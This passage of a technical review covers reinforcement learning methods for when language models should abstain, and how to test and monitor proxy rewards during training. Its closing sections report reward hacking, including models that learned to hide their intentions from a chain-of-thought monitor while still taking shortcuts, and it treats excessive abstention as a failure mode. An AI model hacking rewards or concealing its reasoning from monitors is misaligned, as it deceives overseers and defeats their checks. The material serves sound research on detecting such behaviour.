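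One remedy is to make falling back less attractive until the model has improved. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied choices between a guaranteed reward b and a reward r that the model wins with probability p. In seven conditions, including abstention on school maths problems, no run that started with p·r/b above 1 ended up stuck on the guaranteed option. Some runs that started just below 1 also avoided getting stuck, because practice raised p in time.

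They then trained a model on logic problems with no sure payoff before switching to a reward that put the original model's ratio at 0.92. This model kept choosing the risky option at least 67 percent of the time. When the original model trained with that reward from the start, the share fell to between 4 and 15 percent. The sure option in this test was an unchecked claim, not a fallback, but the payoffs have the same form. The result suggests starting the three-level reward with a low c and raising it only as the success rate rises. However, a low c can also stop a model from falling back, as happened with the maze policy at c = 0.1.

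### GracefulRL

GracefulRL, the method of Arora and colleagues, changes the objective instead. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Since p_S + p_F = 1 − p_E, the average reward is

p_S + c·p_F = (1 − c)·p_S + c·(1 − p_E)

The first term rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors. GracefulRL replaces each of the two probabilities with its logarithm:

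J = (1 − c)·log p_S + c·log(1 − p_E)

The gradient of log p_S is the gradient of p_S divided by p_S. When the policy almost always falls back, the gradient of p_S shrinks in proportion to p_S, and dividing by p_S cancels that shrinkage. If c = 0.4 and a policy uses three adjustable scores to set the probabilities of success, error and fallback to 0.1, 0.1 and 99.8 percent, the gradient on the success score is about 0.0006 for the average reward and about 0.6 for GracefulRL.

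The logarithms also change which policy is best. If p is fixed and below c, setting the derivative of J to zero gives

share of attempts = (1 − c) / (1 − p)

For the task with a 20 percent chance of success and c = 0.4, the best policy under J tries 75 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.25, compared with 0.4 for always falling back. GracefulRL therefore gives up some immediate reward to keep the policy practising.

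In training, GracefulRL estimates the probabilities by counting rollouts. It divides a total weight of 1 − c among the successful rollouts in a group and a total weight of c among all rollouts without errors, then subtracts the group's average weight. If no rollout succeeds, it assigns only the second weight, so rollouts that fall back get more weight than rollouts that make an error.

This also limits the protection against collapse, because the proof covers the exact gradient, not estimates from samples. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, 94 percent of groups of 64 rollouts contain no success, so they provide no push towards trying. In the mazes, runs at c = 0.8 collapsed to always falling back with 16 or 32 rollouts, but kept some success with 64.

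*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduced the general form of this objective, shows that the objective is an infinite sum whose terms depend on the best reward among one rollout, two, three and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. A larger group of rollouts captures more of the rest, which helps explain why more rollouts matter.

### Results in mazes, maths and Minesweeper

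In the mazes, GracefulRL succeeded more often and made fewer errors than two stronger baselines. One kept c at a fraction of the policy's current success rate, and the other changed the updates to help the policy escape near-certain choices.

For maths, Arora and colleagues trained each language model with five values of c at once. A sentence in the prompt set the level of caution, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). On problems from the AIME maths competition, the most cautious setting cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while its success rate fell by 3.1 points.

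Assuming the model almost never abstained at c = 0, its success rate fell from about 21 to 18 percent, a loss of about one in seven correct answers. However, two thirds of the answers it gave were right, compared with about one in five before. Both figures come from the same model with different prompts.

The maths baselines failed in several ways:

- With c = 0.4, RLOO made a 1.7-billion-parameter model abstain on every training problem. GracefulRL reached 21 percent success and 58 percent abstention.
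- Tying c to the current success rate eventually eliminated abstention in both models. In the larger one, abstention first rose to about 30 percent, then collapsed around step 850.
- RLCR trains a model to state its confidence, and a threshold then decides which answers to withhold. It had less success than GracefulRL at the same error rate.

RLCR was a fairly weak baseline here. The larger model's AIME accuracy peaked around step 400, then fell as its confidence scores improved, and the smaller model gave only three confidence values, all 0.2 or lower.

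In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. Running out of turns without uncovering a mine counted as the fallback. The table shows results on 500 test boards.

| Training method | Success (%) | Fallback (%) | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone (c = 0) | 67.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
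| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6 | 20.8 | 5.6 |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

At c = 0.5, GracefulRL improved both success and safety. Arora and colleagues suggest that a reward for staying safe leads the model to positions from which it can still win. The model trained for success alone made many of its errors late in the game, when only a gamble could still earn a reward. The boards may also have helped, because every one could be solved by careful reasoning, without guessing. The 10-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of boards, but each setting seems to have had only one training run, so some of the gain could be variation between runs.

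Arora and colleagues did not test GracefulRL on coding agents, long tasks or training with rollouts from an older policy. They also note that a suitable fallback can be hard to define. Restoring a database is a clear fallback, but a half-finished piece of research may not have one.

### Adapting the reward for uncertainty

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces both overconfidence and excessive abstention to combining a fixed reward for uncertainty with GRPO's group average. An uncertain answer gets a negative advantage when its reward, c, is below the group's average, which happens exactly when more than a share c of the definite answers are right. The paper calls this a bias towards overconfidence, although on any single question the three-level reward does favour a definite answer in that case. But all questions share the same parameters, so a model that trains mostly on questions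 it can answer may stop abstaining on the others too.

The model starts to abstain too often when right answers are rare. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an uncertain answer c = 0.8, and a group has one right answer, four wrong ones and three uncertain ones. The average reward is 0.425. The right answer is 0.575 above the average and the three uncertain answers are a combined 1.125 above it, so the update pushes about twice as hard towards abstaining as towards the right answer. As uncertain answers become more common, their combined push grows at first.

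Both failures appeared in maths training. With fixed rewards, a strong Qwen3 model hardly ever abstained, while a weaker Llama model abstained on everything when c was 0.5 or more.

UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An uncertain answer then gets the right answers' advantage multiplied by

gain = [W / (U + W)] · (1 − U) − [R / (R + W)] · U

where R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain answers in the group. The first part encourages abstention when errors are common, and the second discourages it when the model already abstains often or usually answers correctly. Zeng and colleagues describe equal shares of the three as the neutral point, but the printed formula gives a gain of 1/6 there. If half of the definite answers are right, the gain reaches zero when about 44 percent of all answers are uncertain.

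This feedback prevents constant abstention but encourages some abstention on easy questions. Even if 90 percent of definite answers are right, the feedback balances when about 22 percent of responses are uncertain. UCPO also discards groups whose definite answers are all right or all wrong. The model therefore learns nothing about abstaining from a question it always gets wrong, whereas GracefulRL would push it to fall back.

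On maths, 28.5 percent of the Llama model's definite answers were right after training with UCPO, compared with 20.1 percent with GRPO. On general multiple-choice questions, the share rose from 49.3 to 58.6 percent, but the F1 score, which also penalises abstention, fell from 49.3 to 43.1. A Qwen3 model trained with GRPO correctly answered 46 percent of the general questions on which the UCPO-trained version abstained, compared with 73 percent overall. The UCPO-trained version therefore abstained on harder questions, but the model could have answered many of them.

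### Keeping the decision outside the model

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether a model needs to learn to abstain. They trained models only for accuracy, then used a small classifier on the models' internal activations to decide which answers to withhold. On average, 22.6 percent of the answers given were wrong, compared with 32.0 percent for UCPO when it answered the same share of questions. An engineer can also change that share after training by adjusting the classifier's threshold. With another method, TruthRL, retraining models with three different abstention rewards changed the share by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

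Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with this kind of classifier, so it is unclear which works better on single questions. In Minesweeper, a filter on final answers would come too late, because the model has to decide at every move whether to take a risk.

Che and colleagues also recommend separating the two decisions. They require the model to answer every training question and report its confidence, and they apply a threshold to that confidence only when people use the model. A controller could likewise always propose a change and estimate the chance that it will help. If it tried every proposal during its training runs, it would keep learning from the results, and a fixed threshold could later determine when to keep the default.

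## Testing whether a signal still carries information

A threshold on a controller's confidence works only while high confidence is associated with good results. Training can weaken that link, as it can for any proxy. Testing a proxy before a run shows only how well it works for the model at that point, so engineers also need to keep testing it during the run.

### How many labels a test needs

The simplest test is to get gold labels for some examples and measure their correlation with the proxy. Small samples often show a correlation by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation r, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, engineers need about

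n = 3 + (2.8 / atanh r)²

labelled examples. Here atanh r is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, which is almost equal to r when r is small.

| True correlation | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | about 780 |

Failing the test with fewer labels is only weak evidence against a proxy, because a proxy with a true correlation of 0.3 would fail about three times in four with 20 labels.

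These numbers also limit how fast a controller can detect that its proxy has failed, because labels from before the failure describe a relationship that no longer holds. If a run collects five labels every 100 steps, it takes 1,700 steps to collect 85 and 15,600 to collect 780. A partial failure is harder to detect than a complete one. Detecting a drop in correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 takes about 180 new labels, even if engineers know the earlier value exactly. Failures therefore take longest to detect in weak proxies, which add little even while they work.

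### When the average correlation misleads

A proxy can correlate fairly well with the reference labels across all examples and still fail at the comparisons the controller makes. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer captured 21 percent of the gain that a perfect choice would give over a random one.

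This is because some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and the judge's scores reflect this. Differences between prompts account for 74 percent of the variance in the scores and 81 percent in the labels. Landesberg's figures imply that differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the 0.47. GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean reward, so it would discard most of what this judge gets right. But Landesberg tested only the choice among fixed answers and did not train a policy.

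Part of the problem was the scoring format. In about two thirds of pairs, the judge gave both answers the same score. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21 to 61 percent.

Selecting examples by proxy score lowers the correlation between proxy and target, even when nothing is wrong with the proxy. If the two follow normal distributions with an overall correlation of 0.5, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth is only about 0.23, and detecting it takes about 145 labels instead of 29. Examples that the proxy overrates are also more common among the top scorers. Some of the test labels should therefore come from the examples the controller would select.

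### Replacing the proxy

A correlation does not show whether the controller makes good use of the proxy. To test that, engineers can repeat the run with the proxy replaced by something empty:

- A constant removes all variation. The result depends partly on which constant they choose, since it may happen to be a good or a bad setting.
- Shuffled values keep the same average and spread but break the link between each reading and its example. If the controller uses only the batch average, shuffling within a batch changes nothing, so engineers have to shuffle between steps instead.
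- Random numbers also change the range of values. A bad result may mean that the controller has lost information, or that it reacts badly to readings unlike those it normally gets.

GAC lost accuracy with all three replacements, which shows that it was using its proxies. But a controller can depend on its proxy and still be worse than no controller, so the comparison also needs a default run. Shuffled values are usually the most useful replacement for this purpose:

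| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The real proxy does best, and the shuffled proxy matches the default | The proxy helps, and losing it is safe |
| The real proxy does best, and the shuffled proxy does worse than the default | The proxy helps, but losing it is harmful |
| The real and shuffled proxies do equally well, and both beat the default | The gain comes from something else, such as a better average setting |
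| The shuffled proxy beats the real one | The proxy is misleading |

Engineers can also test a controller by removing one feature of its behaviour at a time. Choi and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on academic questions by replaying a schedule that LogFloor had found with a small model, which saved 60.3 percent of the training rounds. Most of the saving disappeared when they used the schedule's average mixture throughout or reversed its order, so the benefit came largely from the order of the skills.

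The default run should get as much compute as the controller uses in total, including any search. In one comparison by Choi and colleagues, RegMix saved 40.1 percent of the compute for training the large model, but the saving fell to 23.8 percent when they counted RegMix's experiments on small models.

Run-to-run variation limits these comparisons too. In the GAC experiments, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 points for the full method and 0.7 to 0.9 points with a corrupted proxy. If the standard deviation is 0.7 points for both versions, reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about nine runs of each. With three runs of each, the true difference would have to be about two points to be detected reliably.

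### Auditing during a run

Tests before a run can miss problems that appear only later. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking will take hold, which it defines as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts exploit the reward. In its coding experiments, runs that started with more hacking did not necessarily reach that point sooner. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that early in training, policies tended to exploit a reward's preference for certain words or a certain tone. Self-praise emerged later, so a single early audit would have missed it.

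An audit needs information about correctness from outside the training loop. The training record contains the questions, the answers and the verdicts of the verifier (the program or model that checks the answers). A wrong answer that the verifier accepts looks the same in this record as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that monitors using only the training record have no advantage in detecting hacks, however complete the record is.

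*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an outside test can reveal a failure. A policy trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as its verifier kept earning higher rewards, but its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, the HealthBench score improved until the end of training.

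An audit can use a fixed set of labelled examples that the controller never trains on, like the held-out questions in the LogFloor experiments. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to tell whether a judge has changed. The judge regularly rescores 200 answers that people have already rated. Since the answers and ratings stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge.

If a reward comes from a judge that another company can update without notice, the judge could become stricter and lower the policy's scores. A controller might then restore an old checkpoint for no reason. In one of Li's simulations, the monitor rescored 50 old answers too rarely and blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. It never blamed the product when it rescored 200 answers four times as often.

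Engineers cannot use a fixed set of answers to detect a policy that learns to exploit an unchanged reward model, because the old answers do not contain the new trick. They need labels for the policy's latest answers, and should choose at least some of these answers at random. If they label only the answers the controller selected, they will miss good ones it rejected. If they use labels requested because a vote looked doubtful, as in CARE, they will underestimate how accurate the votes are.

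*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) selects cases for human audit at random while limiting the long-run share of human labels. The chance of an audit can vary from case to case, provided the program records it. A standard correction then gives more weight to audited cases that were unlikely to be selected. For example, a human label counts ten times if its case had a 10 percent chance of an audit, and twice if the chance was 50 percent.

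Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, can give more precise estimates from the same number of labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* to build a monitor that raises an alarm when the average error has clearly risen by more than a set tolerance. The monitor has a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

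### Detecting a change

A controller that continually checks its proxy has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that repeating an ordinary test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first positive result, raises the error rate above its nominal level. In Li's measurements, a test with a nominal 5 percent error rate, repeated after every new reading, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed.

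Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1 and raising an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair or worse, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent, however often anyone checks. Li runs ten series, one for each direction of change in each of five quality scores, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10 percent. The measured false-alarm rate was 3 percent. After a real update that made the judge slightly more lenient, the method raised the alarm in 97 percent of runs. Page–Hinkley, an older method that Li tuned to a similar false-alarm limit, raised it in 8 percent. On a second dataset, the figures were 83 and 40 percent.

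Another standard method is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to detect when a model's reasoning becomes confident, but the same rule can monitor a proxy. After each reading, it updates a total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + Z)

Z is the logarithm of a ratio: the likelihood of the reading if the proxy had failed, divided by its likelihood if the proxy still worked. Evidence of failure raises the total, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold h. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay a later alarm.

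Accumulating evidence helps most with slow changes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which a simulated machine wears out over 200 steps. At first its behaviour is almost normal, so methods that look for individual outliers detect nothing, but CUSUM can add up many small deviations. Outlier methods do well when the change is sudden and large.

### Weighing false alarms against delay

Suppose engineers label random answers one at a time and measure how far the proxy's score exceeds the gold score. Let x be this gap in standard deviations above its usual average. If the proxy starts to overrate answers, the average of x rises from 0 to 0.5. For normally distributed gaps, the CUSUM term is

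Z = 0.5x − 0.125

The term averages −0.125 while the proxy works and +0.125 after it fails. The table uses a standard approximation for how long CUSUM takes to raise an alarm. The last two columns give the expected total penalty for 1,000 labels with a working proxy followed by one failure. Each label of delay after the failure adds 1 to the penalty, and a false alarm adds either 10 or 100.

| Threshold h | Labels between false alarms | Delay in labels | Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 100 |
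|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 21 | 61 | 419 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 37 | 42 | 85 |
| 7 | 15,600 | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| 9 | 116,000 | 69 | 69 | 70 |

Of these thresholds, 5 is best if the penalty for a false alarm is 10, and 7 is best if it is 100. Raising the threshold by 2 makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer but adds only 16 labels of delay. *Trivium* (2026) states the general rule: the threshold should grow with the logarithm of the run's length, and the delay is roughly the threshold divided by the information in each reading. If the failure shifted the gap by only 0.25 standard deviations, each reading would carry a quarter as much information, and the delay would be nearly four times as long.

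The average gap can stay at zero even if the proxy becomes random, as long as it isn't too high or too low on average. Engineers can detect this by standardising the proxy and gold scores and monitoring their product, whose average is the correlation. With a threshold of 5, detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.3 to zero would take roughly 100 labels, close to the 85 needed for a single test before the run.

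### Leaving and resuming control

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that detecting a change and responding to it are separate steps. A simple response is to use the controller when the estimated correlation is above a threshold and the default otherwise. But if the true correlation is near the threshold, noise in the estimate will keep switching the controller on and off. Each switch can harm training, as when VeLO took over a partly trained network and the loss jumped.

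Separate thresholds for giving up and resuming control prevent most of this switching. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and each check uses 100 new labels, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. With a single threshold at 0.2, the run would switch at about half of the checks. If the controller gives up control below 0.1 and resumes it only above 0.3, the rate falls to about 15 percent. With thresholds of 0 and 0.4, it is about 2 percent. The wider gap also makes the controller slower to give up control when the proxy fails and to resume it when the proxy recovers.

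The run has to keep measuring the proxy and collecting labels while it follows the default, or it will have no evidence for resuming control. If the proxy failed because training was exploiting it, its correlation with the labels may rise during the fallback only because the exploitation has stopped, and fall again once the controller resumes. Resuming with a small weight on the proxy would limit the damage while new labels arrive.

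### When training optimises against the check

Once a check affects training, the run can improve the check's result without improving the target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that this applies to measurements used for early stopping as well as those added to the loss.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest audit score is enough to make that score misleading. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and engineers pick the one that scores highest on 500 audit questions. If the errors in the 20 scores are independent, the highest score will be about 74 percent on average. The engineers would need a second set of questions, not used in the choice, to see that the chosen checkpoint is no more accurate than the others.

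The effect is stronger when the check is part of the loss. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training early when too many answers have the unusual internal representations that their penalty discourages. This signal needs no labels, but when the penalty is on, the share of unusual answers could fall either because the policy has stopped exploiting the reward model or because it has found ways to exploit it that look normal by this measure.

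OpenAI researchers found a similar problem in 2025 with a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. According to *CoT Monitoring*, adding the monitor to the reward helped at first, but with too much optimisation the models hid their intentions and still hacked the reward at a significant rate.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports the same effect in a Google training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

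Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common during the run. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the total rose, and the number that the model openly mentioned fell by only about 10 percent. A controller that counted hacking-related words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The problem was visible in the solutions because they were evidence separate from the penalised reasoning.
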